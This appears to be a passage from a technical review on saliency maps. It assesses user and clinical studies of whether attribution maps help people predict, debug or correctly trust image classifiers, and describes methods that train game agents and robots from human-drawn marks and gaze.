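The task mattered more than the attribution method. Müller divides the tasks by whether they direct people's attention to the AI or to the image:

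| | Tasks about the AI | Tasks about the image |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | What will the model answer? Does it rely on a shortcut? | Which species is this bird? Is there a tumour? |
| Best evidence of a benefit | Finding biases | Learning to tell similar categories apart |
| When maps usually helped | When the model was wrong | When the model was right |

Suppose a model labels a photograph of a husky "wolf" because there is snow in the background. Someone asked to predict the model's answer will probably say "husky", because that is what they see. Predicting this way works whenever the model is right, so a saliency map can't add much in those cases. When the model is wrong, a highlight on the snow may be the only warning. Müller cites research suggesting that maps help people realise that a model can fail on an image they find easy.

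If the person has to name the animal instead, a highlight on the snow doesn't help and could mislead someone who can't tell huskies from wolves. A map of a correct prediction is more useful because it shows a novice which features to look at. In the studies of category learning, people who got maps as feedback during training classified images more accurately in a later test. For ordinary classification, whether easy or hard, Müller found hardly any convincing benefit.

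### Predicting what a model will do

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used forward simulation to measure understanding in three experiments with online workers, each with about 240 people after screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Most groups also saw saliency maps for the five images they studied, but no group saw maps for the new ones.

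Removing the maps for the test was sensible, because a method that encoded the model's answer in its map would let people predict that answer perfectly without learning anything about the model.

The first experiment used a model that told huskies from wolves by the background. The second used one that distinguished two families of leaves, which is difficult for people who aren't botanists. The third used a model that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. This table shows average accuracy over the three tests for some of the groups:

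| Task | No explanation | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 65.6% | 74.0% | 82.5% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 60.0% | 55.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM was the best method for the huskies, where people needed to notice a large area of snow or grass. The plain gradient didn't help significantly there but was among the best for the leaves. None of the six methods helped with the foxes.

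Another group saw maps, computed without the model, of whatever was visually conspicuous in each image. In the husky experiment, this group did slightly worse than people who saw no maps. The benefit of the real maps therefore came from what they showed about the model, not just from having something extra to look at.

Colin and colleagues considered several reasons for the failure with foxes. The maps were about as faithful as in the other experiments, according to a standard test that deletes the highlighted pixels and measures how far the model's score drops. Across methods, more faithful maps weren't more useful, and may have been slightly less useful. The best predictor of failure was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. If the maps highlight the ears of both foxes, people know where to look but still have to work out which property of the ears matters. Highlighted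 heads make it hard to distinguish bird species for the same reason. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three tasks that also differed in many other ways.

### Finding bugs and unknown shortcuts

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at dog photographs with a model's predictions and saliency maps, then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

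For a normal model, the median rating was 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a model that relied on the background, the medians were 2, 2 and 3, in the same order. Most participants noticed that its maps didn't highlight what they had expected, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The maps would have helped little with that bug, because training on wrong labels hardly changed them.

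Real shortcuts are harder to find when people don't know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image. In the study, 200 people rated dog classifiers on the same scale as before, but the researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

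| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Müller counts this study as evidence that maps help, because people who weren't warned gave the shortcut model a 3 with maps and a 4 without them. Adebayo and colleagues count it as a failure, because a 3 is the middle of the scale and doesn't amount to rejecting the model. Their reading seems more relevant to a company deciding whether to use a model. People with maps gave the shortcut model a 3 whether or not they were warned, one point below the normal model. Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores clearly rejected the shortcut model.

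The maps themselves were part of the problem. Adebayo and colleagues added a tag to images and measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For dog breeds, gradient maps scored 0.71 when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. For X-rays of hands, the scores were 0.65 and 0.56. A person who saw the tag highlighted would often wrongly conclude that the network relied on it, as with Clark and colleagues' watermarks. If the engineer opens only images without a tag, the map has no tag to highlight. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the maps were unreliable even for researchers who knew about it.

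Colin and colleagues' participants did much better with the husky model, but the model had misclassified half the images they studied, and snow filled much of the picture. An engineer has a harder time finding the problem when the model is highly accurate and the cue is a small tag in a few images. Müller also describes interviews in which professional developers said maps helped them think of possible problems. But some stopped looking after they found one apparent bug in a few examples, without checking whether it affected the rest of the data.

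Adebayo and colleagues recommend using maps to test a specific suspicion. For example, an engineer who suspects that the model relies on the hospital tag would collect images that contain the tag and map the output for the diagnosis it might be tied to. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well all kinds of explanations reveal unknown shortcuts and argues, less pessimistically than Adebayo and colleagues, that some may be effective.

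### How correct does an explanation have to be?

People can often recognise a dog in a photograph even if the heatmap is useless, so photographs are a poor way to test how much a heatmap's errors matter. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used lines on a graph that had no everyday meaning. Each line varied at random over 200 points, with an added peak or valley 30 points wide. A simulated AI labelled the line "A" if the addition was a peak and "B" if it was a valley. The random part of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a heatmap to find the added one.

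A fully correct heatmap was centred on the added peak or valley. It showed people where to look but didn't reveal the label. To make the heatmap less correct, Baer and colleagues slid the highlight sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right part of the line, without changing anything else about its appearance. At 70%, about 21 of the 30 highlighted points were still the right ones.

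Each of the 200 participants saw only one of the four kinds of heatmap. They predicted the AI's label for 20 lines and learned the right answer after each one, then predicted 20 more without feedback. They could see the heatmap throughout. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

| Correctness of heatmap | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | People who described the right pattern |
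|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People's accuracy was clearly lower with 70% correct heatmaps than with 100% correct ones, but it hardly fell further at 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the data fit anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which errors in the explanation make it almost useless. However, people with 70% correct heatmaps were already close to guessing, so a steady decline that stops near 50% accuracy would look much the same.

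The averages also combine people who worked out how to use the heatmaps with people who didn't. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, while many others did no better than guessing. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. The errors mostly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use the heatmap. Across the four groups, 23 participants described only the highlighting, not the line underneath it.

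Some people predicted the AI's outputs accurately but couldn't correctly describe the pattern it used. Of the 23 people who did well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 described the right pattern, 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. The wrong answers included the overall trend of the line and the position of the highlight. Some of these people may have learned to match shapes with labels without being able to put the rule into words, while others may have misunderstood it. An engineer can't distinguish these cases from a forward simulation score, and the difference matters if the engineer plans to change the model based on what people say about it.

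The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so a 70% correct heatmap may have been worse than none, or just no help. Real attribution methods also make errors other than shifting a highlight sideways, so neither 70% nor 85% is a sound pass mark for a real method. The experiment complicates Colin and colleagues' finding that faithfulness scores don't predict usefulness, because large errors clearly hurt when nothing else about the explanation changed.

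### Why more agreement can look like better judgement

In 2021, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested whether saliency maps helped people judge a model's labels for photographs. According to Müller, the maps made no difference to how well people judged whether a label matched an everyday object. They also made no overall difference for dog breeds, and people did worse with them when the researchers had altered the images to fool the model. Müller suggests that the maps convinced people who didn't know the breeds that wrong labels were right. Expertise in AI didn't help, and examples of similar images were more useful than maps.

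Several studies in the review found that maps made people agree with a model more often without making them more accurate. Even when accuracy does rise, the cause may be agreement alone. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model is right with probability $p$, and a person accepts its answer with probability $a$, whether or not it is right. The person's accuracy is

$$pa + (1-p)(1-a).$$

Raising the acceptance rate $a$ by one percentage point changes the person's accuracy by $2p - 1$ points, where $p$ is the model's accuracy. If the model is right 70% of the time and a map raises acceptance from 80% to 90%, the person's accuracy rises from 62% to 66%, even though they are no better at telling the model's correct answers from its mistakes. Their accuracy rises from 80% to 90% when the model is right and falls from 20% to 10% when it is wrong.

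This is probably one reason why benefits in tasks about the image usually appear when the model is right. It is also a good reason to report results separately for the model's correct and incorrect answers, and to compare people with the model alone. In the example, the model alone would be right 70% of the time, more often than the person with the map. In Müller's review, people with maps usually did no better than the model alone.

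### Clinicians and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each reviewed descriptions, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

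The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then assessed six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image explanations.

| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
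| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians lost about 11 points of accuracy with the biased model, and explanations recovered only about 2 of them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Plausible effects ranged from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a substantial benefit is still possible. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

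This result is more troubling because, as Jabbour told The Hospitalist, the team had expected clinicians to notice that the biased models' explanations focused entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of maps that pointed to low bone density in patients over 80. So these maps were faithful enough to expose the bias, but they didn't keep it from misleading clinicians.

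The clinicians took an online survey, with no real patients and no colleagues to consult. Some may not have known how to interpret a heatmap, and other specialists might have done better. But if a hospital used the maps as a safeguard, clinicians like these would be the ones interpreting them.

### What newer clinical studies add

Clinical research on explanations has grown quickly. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations, 23 of them from 2025. Most used attribution maps. The median study had only ten clinicians, and they rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk.

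Of the 34 studies that directly measured clinical decisions, 68% reported a positive effect. This result appears much more favorable than Müller's for images, but some of the benefits attributed to explanations came from the AI itself. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Ud Din and colleagues list the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive effects, although most of it came with the prediction alone, and the 0.8 points gained by adding the map were not statistically significant.

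Another study tested a model and its Grad-CAM maps with 45 physicians in a working emergency department. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. In the JAMA experiment, by contrast, biased predictions clearly affected clinicians' judgements. Perhaps doctors treating real patients have more information and more reason to trust their own view. If so, online experiments may exaggerate the benefits and dangers of AI advice, though one emergency department isn't enough to settle this.

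In a study of breast cancer diagnosis with 28 clinicians, adding more detailed explanations made the system harder to understand and reduced diagnostic accuracy, but had no effect on trust.

### Can a map warn of a wrong diagnosis?

A saliency map could still be useful if it looked different when the model was wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with two networks trained on chest X-rays from an American research hospital. They ran the networks on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

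The researchers first compared Grad-CAM maps with radiologists on 520 findings from Stanford. A map scored a hit if its brightest point fell inside the area that experts had outlined. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, scored a hit for 57.5% of the findings, and ViT-B/16, a transformer, for 38.1%. Radiologists who marked a single point for each finding scored 88.8%. Hit rates varied greatly by condition. DenseNet-121's maps located an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time at the training hospital, but thickening of the lung's lining only 5.3% of the time in Hanoi.

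A map that misses the disease may still be faithful, because the network may have based its answer on something outside the outlined area. Either way, the map is of little help to a radiologist trying to find the disease.

Chapagai and colleagues then tested whether the maps could help find false alarms, which made up 47% to 66% of the findings the networks reported. For each map, they calculated how concentrated the highlighting was on the chest, relative to the chest's area in the image. They compared this measure with the network's *margin*, how far its score was above the threshold for reporting a finding.

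The test measured how often a correct report scored higher than a false alarm, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. At the training hospital, DenseNet-121's margin scored 0.646 and its Grad-CAM maps 0.484. In Hanoi, the margin scored 0.685 and the maps 0.618. Combining the two was no better. When the researchers set up the combination at the training hospital and used it elsewhere, the confidence intervals for both networks ruled out an improvement of more than 0.011.

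For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, adding the maps made the warning system worse. Among findings with similar confidence at the training hospital, those with maps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. The system had learned the training hospital's pattern, so it gave the wrong advice in Hanoi.

In Hanoi, 56.6% of the findings DenseNet-121 reported were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3%. If a hospital can show its radiologists only one extra piece of information, it should probably show them the model's confidence.

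The experiment involved no human readers, and checking whether a map concentrates on the chest is a crude test. Nearly all of DenseNet-121's maps passed, whether the finding was right or wrong. A radiologist might notice that a map highlights the wrong lung, which this test cannot detect. But the JAMA experiment is a reason to doubt that clinicians would always act on what they noticed.

### How over-reliance arises

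*Over-reliance* means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. A saliency map can encourage this even when the map is faithful. If a model reports a tumour and highlights a patch of lung, the radiologist looks there, and almost any patch has some texture that could pass for a tumour. Because the patch seems to fit the label, the radiologist may take the map as confirmation, although it came from the same model as the label and isn't independent evidence.

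Müller's review contains evidence for several parts of this account. When a map highlights an informative area, people tend to infer that the model is right. In one study, when the maps were well placed and easy to interpret, people agreed with the model whether or not it was right. In another, medical experts who saw maps diagnosed disease in normal images. A map can also draw attention away from areas it doesn't highlight, so people miss features that the model missed.

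In one study, people who saw maps agreed more with a model's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones than people who saw no explanations, the opposite of what a good safeguard would do. In another, distorting the maps made no difference to how accurately people estimated the age of a face. If people don't respond to the quality of a map, they can't use it to catch errors. Knowing which wrinkles the model used may not help much anyway, because the hard part is judging age from them.

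The clinicians in the JAMA experiment faced a similar difficulty. A highlight on the bones is a reason to distrust the model, but it doesn't show whether the patient has pneumonia. A clinician who rejects the prediction still has to make the diagnosis alone, and the prediction may already have influenced them.

### Why ratings of trust are poor evidence

Designers often ask people whether an explanation increased their trust. They can't tell from the answer whether the explanation is useful, because a good explanation of a bad model should reduce trust. A map that raises trust in good and bad models alike will raise the average trust rating while making people more likely to accept mistakes.

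In Ud Din and colleagues' review, explanations increased trust more often than they improved safety. Of the 33 studies that directly measured trust, 73% found that explanations increased it. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from the model's mistakes. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians went along with the model 86% of the time on cases the researchers had deliberately chosen because the model got them wrong.

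People also misjudge their own understanding. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59% of participants shown fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 55% correct heatmaps, 37% agreed, although participants' predictions were only 2.5 points more accurate than guessing. Ratings of understanding were weakly to moderately related to accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, but mostly unrelated when they weren't. Even with correct heatmaps, the relationship held mainly among people who predicted well.

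### When checking is cheap

Baer and colleagues cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI and improved decisions. Fok and Weld, whose argument Müller discusses, argue that this happens only sometimes because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. If checking the answer takes as much effort as solving the problem, people who are busy or unsure will tend to accept it.

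A saliency map makes some answers much easier to check. If a model labels a photograph "bird" and the map highlights a branch, anyone can look at the branch to see whether a bird is there. The chess players in Puri and colleagues' study could look at the highlighted pieces and work out whether a move would win. Müller cites older research on visual inspection in which correct highlighting consistently helped people find targets. She couldn't confirm this for saliency maps, because the relevant studies compared people who had both AI and maps with people who had neither.

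Highlighting doesn't make other answers easier to check. A highlight on a dog's head doesn't help someone who can't tell the two possible breeds apart. If the model classifies an X-ray as normal, no single region can confirm it, so the radiologist still has to search the whole image. In the older inspection research, people missed real targets and reported targets that weren't there when the highlighting was wrong.

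The two clinical studies in which safety improved changed more than the map. Ud Din and colleagues describe one approach as "frictional" AI, which deliberately makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking. The other gave clinicians contrasting "judicial" explanations to weigh against each other. Both approaches require more effort from clinicians, so they are evidence that prompting people to check can help, but not that making the check easier is enough.

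Examples may be a better way to make checking easier. A radiologist who sees the new scan next to similar scans with known diagnoses can compare them without guessing why a highlighted patch affected the model's output. In one clinical study in the review, diagnostic accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with example-based explanations. This small gain fits Müller's finding that saliency maps did worse than extended maps or other kinds of explanation in 76% of the studies that compared them. Maps combined with examples or named concepts did better than maps alone in every study that tried the combination.

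## How do people teach agents by marking what matters?

A trainer who can only answer "good" or "bad" gives an agent very little information. In the stop sign example, a car told only "bad" can learn that it shouldn't have driven on, but not whether the reason was the sign, a parked van, a shadow on the road or something else in view. In Guan and colleagues' experiments with EXPAND, each state is four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and each label adds a single yes or no. An agent can learn from labels alone, but it needs enough of them, in varied enough scenes, to rule out the van and the shadow. A box around the sign should make many of those scenes unnecessary.

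A trainer's label of "good" is ambiguous. In COACH, an earlier training method, it means "better than what the agent usually does", so a trainer should stop praising an action once the agent has mastered it. Guan and colleagues take it to mean that the action is right, whatever the agent currently does, so the agent can store old labels and keep learning from them after its policy has changed.

### Collecting labels and marks

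After every four games, EXPAND replays the latest one for the trainer, who can pause it, slow it down or skip any moment. The trainer presses one key for "good" or another for "bad", and marks the objects that mattered.

Drawing boxes on every frame would be tedious, so software detects the objects and tracks them from frame to frame. In the racing game Enduro, it highlights all the lanes and cars, and the trainer removes the irrelevant ones or adds any that it missed. Guan and colleagues see this as an example of the symbolic interfaces that Kambhampati and colleagues argue for, since the trainer picks objects and the software converts them into pixels. People react late, so the software applies each label and its boxes to the frames shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds earlier, on the assumption that the same objects mattered throughout.

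### From a label to a loss

Training adjusts a network to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. EXPAND works with Q-values, the agent's estimates of the total future reward for each action. If the trainer labels action $a$ in state $s$, the *advantage loss* is

$$L_{\text{good}} = \max_b Q(s,b) - Q(s,a),$$

$$L_{\text{bad}} = Q(s,a) - \Big(\max_{b \neq a} Q(s,b) - 0.05\Big) \quad \text{if } a \text{ has the highest Q-value, and 0 otherwise.}$$

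For a "good" action, the loss is the difference between the agent's highest rating for any action and its rating for that one. A "bad" action adds a loss only while the agent rates it highest. The margin of 0.05 keeps that loss above zero even when the second-highest action is rated almost the same. The agent also continues to learn from the game's rewards.

### From marks to a loss

EXPAND keeps the marked objects sharp and blurs everything else. If $M$ is 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside, and $G(x)$ is a blurred copy of the frame $x$, the new frame is

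$$x' = M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot G(x),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. (The formula printed in the paper has $M$ and $1 - M$ the other way round, which would blur the marked objects, but this version matches the paper's text and pictures.) Guan and colleagues chose blurring over blacking out because a black square can mean something in a game. In their taxi game, for example, it is the destination.

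Each labelled state gets five copies with different amounts of blur. The trainer's label should hold for these copies too, so EXPAND also computes the advantage loss on them. It then adds an *invariance loss*, which measures how much the Q-values change when the unmarked regions blur:

$$L_I = \operatorname{mean}_{i,a}\,\big|Q(s,a) - Q(s'_i,a)\big|.$$

Here $s'_i$ is one of the blurred copies, and the average is over all copies and actions. The total feedback loss is the advantage loss plus 0.1 times the invariance loss.

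The invariance loss discourages the agent from relying on unmarked regions, but doesn't make it use the marked ones. A network that gave the same Q-values for every screen would have an invariance loss of 0. The agent has to learn from the labels and rewards how to use the marked objects. Drawing a box in EXPAND therefore amounts to claiming that nothing outside it matters, which is a much stronger claim than saying that what's inside it matters.

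### One frame from Enduro

Suppose the agent's car is close behind a slower one and the agent accelerates. The trainer presses "bad" and keeps the boxes around the two cars and the lanes, but leaves the mountains and the score display unmarked. The Q-values might be:

| Action | Original frame | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| Steer left | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Brake | 0.40 | 0.40 |

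In the original frame, accelerating has the highest Q-value, so the advantage loss is 1.20 − (1.00 − 0.05) = 0.25. In the blurred copy, steering left has the highest Q-value, so the advantage loss is 0. The invariance loss is (0.30 + 0.10 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.13. With this one copy, the total is 0.25 + 0 + 0.1 × 0.13 ≈ 0.26.

The cars and lanes are equally sharp in both versions, so the Q-values should have stayed the same. They changed, which means the agent's preference for accelerating depended partly on the mountains or the score. Training now makes accelerating less attractive and brings the two columns closer together. From the label alone, the agent could have learned to stop accelerating whenever it saw those particular mountains.

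### What the marks added

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on Pixel-Taxi, in which a taxi has to pick up the right passenger, and on four Atari games. They compared EXPAND with an agent that got the same labels without marks, and with DQN-TAMER, an earlier method that also combines human feedback with game rewards.

EXPAND learned to play almost perfectly in Pixel-Taxi and Pong with about 35% fewer samples of play. In Enduro it consistently scored above 60 after 80,000 samples, while DQN-TAMER needed 120,000. It also did better in Asterix. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge it beat DQN-TAMER but only matched the agent that learned from labels without marks. Because people give feedback at fixed intervals, an agent that needs less play also needs less feedback.

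The most convincing comparison is with agents trained on frames that were altered without using any marks. Blurring the whole screen or shifting the picture by a few pixels didn't help, and in some games it made performance worse. EXPAND's improvement therefore came from where it blurred rather than from the extra training images alone. Using the blurred copies in only one of the two losses still helped, but less than using them in both.

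Other ways of using the same marks did badly. Ex-AGIL trains a separate network to predict the marks, then uses its predictions to filter what the agent sees. It helped in Pong but hurt performance in the more complex games. Attention-Align penalises the squared difference between the agent's heatmap and the marked boxes, much like explanation losses for classifiers. With this method, the agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games.

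Guan and colleagues suggest that matching the heatmap conflicted with seeking reward, and that this kind of penalty may not suit reinforcement learning, which is less stable. But they took the penalty's weight, 0.1, from earlier work on classifiers. A weaker penalty might have worked, and later experiments with robots make this more plausible.

### Who made the marks?

In most of these experiments, the feedback came from an *oracle*, a program that stands in for the human trainer. Its labels came from agents that had already learned the games, and its boxes came from hand-written rules. In Pong, the rules marked the ball and both paddles in every frame, whatever the agent did, so a single instruction to ignore everything else would have conveyed just as much. The results show that correct marks help, but they don't show that people can supply them.

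In the only test with people, three graduate students trained agents to play Enduro. Guan and colleagues ran each method three times, with at most 30 minutes of human time per run. Trainers gave an average of 2,026 labels when they also made marks and 2,405 when they did not, and the agents trained with marks did significantly better. Guan and colleagues conclude that marking takes little extra effort, since it reduced the number of labels by only 16%.

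These totals come to more than one label per second, so they probably count every frame that a key press covered, and the trainers may have marked far fewer moments. Enduro is also a favourable case, because software can find the cars and lanes. In a game without a good detector, trainers would have to draw most of the boxes themselves, and the test doesn't show how long that would take.

### Predicting the marks

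Trainers can't mark every frame a robot will see. In *ViSaRL*, Liang, Thomason and Bıyık (2024) ask a person to mark a few frames, then train a network to predict the marks for the rest. The person clicks on whatever is relevant to the task, such as a drawer handle, and each click becomes a soft round spot on the saliency map. For their real robot, they used ten marked frames per task.

The predictor then makes a map for every image in a larger collection. An *encoder*, a network that turns images into compact summaries, learns from the images and maps together. Training hides three quarters of the patches, and the loss measures how well the network reconstructs them from the rest. The encoder then stays fixed while the policy learns to act on its summaries.

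Liang and colleagues also tried a simpler convolutional encoder, which they trained along with the policy. The table shows average success on four simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer.

| Input | Convolutional encoder | Transformer encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image only | 46% | 48% |
| Saliency map only | 5% | not tested |
| Image multiplied by the map, which darkens the rest | 36% | not tested |
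| Map used only to train the encoder | not tested | 57% |
| Image and map together | 58% | 65% |

The map was useful as extra information but harmful as a filter. Liang and colleagues suspect that a map alone doesn't show the exact position of the robot's gripper, and that darkened images look too much alike.

With a real robot arm, the maps raised the number of successes from 14 to 27 out of 40. The largest improvement was in putting an apple in a bowl, from 1 success in 10 trials to 6, although 10 trials is a small sample.

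In simulation, the maps may have helped partly by making up for a weakness of the transformer encoder. On the tap-opening task, they raised the transformer encoder's success rate from 18% to 62%, but the convolutional encoder reached 82% without them.

Liang and colleagues also replaced the saliency maps with maps of depth or of surface angles. Neither consistently improved on the camera image alone, so adding a channel of visual information wasn't enough. A saliency predictor trained on general photographs highlighted the robot arm and missed the drawer handle. The arm is the most conspicuous object in the picture, which makes it salient in Itti and Koch's older sense. Liang and colleagues inspected these maps but didn't measure how well a robot would perform with them.

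Unlike EXPAND, the full version of ViSaRL needs a saliency map whenever the robot acts, so any mistakes the predictor makes become part of the robot's input.

### Visual feedback in Uni-RLHF

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) present a web platform for collecting several kinds of human feedback on agents. For visual feedback, the platform highlights objects automatically and the annotator removes the irrelevant ones, as in EXPAND. Their suggested training method follows ViSaRL in adding a predicted saliency map to the image as an extra channel.

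In their example frame from Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator removes the ladders as distractions. Guan and colleagues' oracle marked ladders in the same game as relevant when the player was close to them. Both choices can be right, because a ladder matters when the player is about to climb it but not when the player is jumping over a skull.

Yuan and colleagues recruited about 100 paid workers and collected feedback for 30 tasks. Their experiments tested comparisons between recordings, ratings of qualities such as speed, and marks on important moments, but not visual feedback. To mark important moments, annotators watched an agent move through a maze and picked out frames such as key turns. A network learned to predict the nearest of these key positions, and the policy used the prediction as a subgoal. Average scores rose from 59.5 to 131.7 in a medium-sized maze and from 97.1 to 150.6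 in a large one, though results varied a lot between the three runs. For tasks with many steps, marking important moments may be at least as useful as marking important parts of an image.

### Training robots on human gaze

The newest work doesn't ask people to mark anything and uses their gaze instead. It trains *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. These models divide each image into patches and compute attention weights that link the instruction to the patches. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, add a penalty when these weights differ from human gaze:

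$$L = L_{\text{action}} + \lambda \sum_j G_j \log\frac{G_j}{S_j}.$$

$L_{\text{action}}$ measures how far the model's movements are from a demonstration, $G_j$ is the share of gaze on patch $j$, and $S_j$ is the share of attention. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Suppose someone moving a cup to a plate spends 80% of the time looking at the cup and 20% looking at the plate. If 20% of the model's attention is on the cup, 10% is on the plate and the rest is on the table, the sum is 0.8 log 4 + 0.2 log 2 ≈ 1.25. This adds about 0.001 to the loss when $\lambda$ = 0.001 and about 12.5 when $\lambda$ = 10.

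Few robot datasets include gaze, so Pani and Yang used a network that predicts where people look in first-person videos. On four sets of simulated tasks, the penalty raised average success from 82.0% to 90.8%. In a small test with a real robot, success on three tasks rose by 8 to 12 percentage points.

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used an eye tracker to record where 20 people looked, 300 times a second, as they controlled a robot while watching through one of its cameras. They gave 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks, about 100 hours in total. The model uses several cameras, so software had to find the spot the person was looking at in the other views. It succeeded for 71% of the targets in the right wrist camera and 79% in the left. When it failed, the researchers used the centre of the image.

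The researchers tested the result on 18 real tasks, with 100 trials of each method per task. Gaze raised average success from 48.1% to 58.6% and helped with every task, by between 3 points (hammering a nail) and 25 points (putting a cup on a plate). Success rose from 55.8% to 66.8% in familiar scenes, and from 40.3% to 50.3% when the researchers moved objects, changed their appearance or added distractors. The gain in percentage points was no larger in the altered scenes, which suggests that gaze did not mainly teach the robot to ignore distractions.

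### How strong should the guidance be?

Both studies varied the weight of the penalty.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Pani and Yang, simulated tasks | Pani and colleagues, six real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gaze) | 82.0% | 59.5% |
| 0.001 | 90.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.01 | 82.2% | 58.0% |
| 10 | 41.6% | 38.0% |

A weight of 0.01 was already enough to remove the benefit, so this method needs careful tuning. *GABRIL* (2025) helps explain why. It trains a network to match the activity of its last convolutional layer to an expert's gaze, to prevent mistakes like copying the dashboard light. It notes that a network that kept only gaze-related information would resist misleading cues but choose bad actions, because it would lack other information it needs. Experts also sometimes look at distractions.

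These results make Attention-Align's failure seem like weaker evidence against matching attention in general. However, the robots learned by copying demonstrations, which is more stable than trial and error, and the studies measured attention and its mismatch differently. The weights of 0.1 and 0.001 therefore aren't directly comparable.

Pani and Yang also tried blurring everything away from the predicted gaze. On one set of tasks, the success rate was 78.5%, compared with 85.9% for a model without gaze. They suggest that the robot lost useful context, such as the shape of the table. A similar idea worked better in *Look, Focus, Act* (2025), whose robots see sharply where a person would look and coarsely elsewhere. These robots matched or beat standard vision networks, coped better with distractors and needed less computation. The difference may be that *Look, Focus, Act* built this kind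 of vision into the network, whereas Pani and Yang gave blurred images to a standard encoder. EXPAND avoids losing context because its agents always see the full, sharp screen when they play.

### What each kind of mark costs and conveys

| Kind of mark | What the person does | What else it requires | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn boxes | Draws rectangles on a recording | Very little | A deliberate judgement about any region |
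| Object selection | Removes irrelevant objects | A detector for that game or scene | A deliberate judgement about whole objects |
| Clicks on a few frames | Clicks on relevant parts | A network that predicts the remaining maps | What matters for the task as a whole |
| Gaze | Performs the task | An eye tracker, calibrated for each person and day | Where the person looked, and when |

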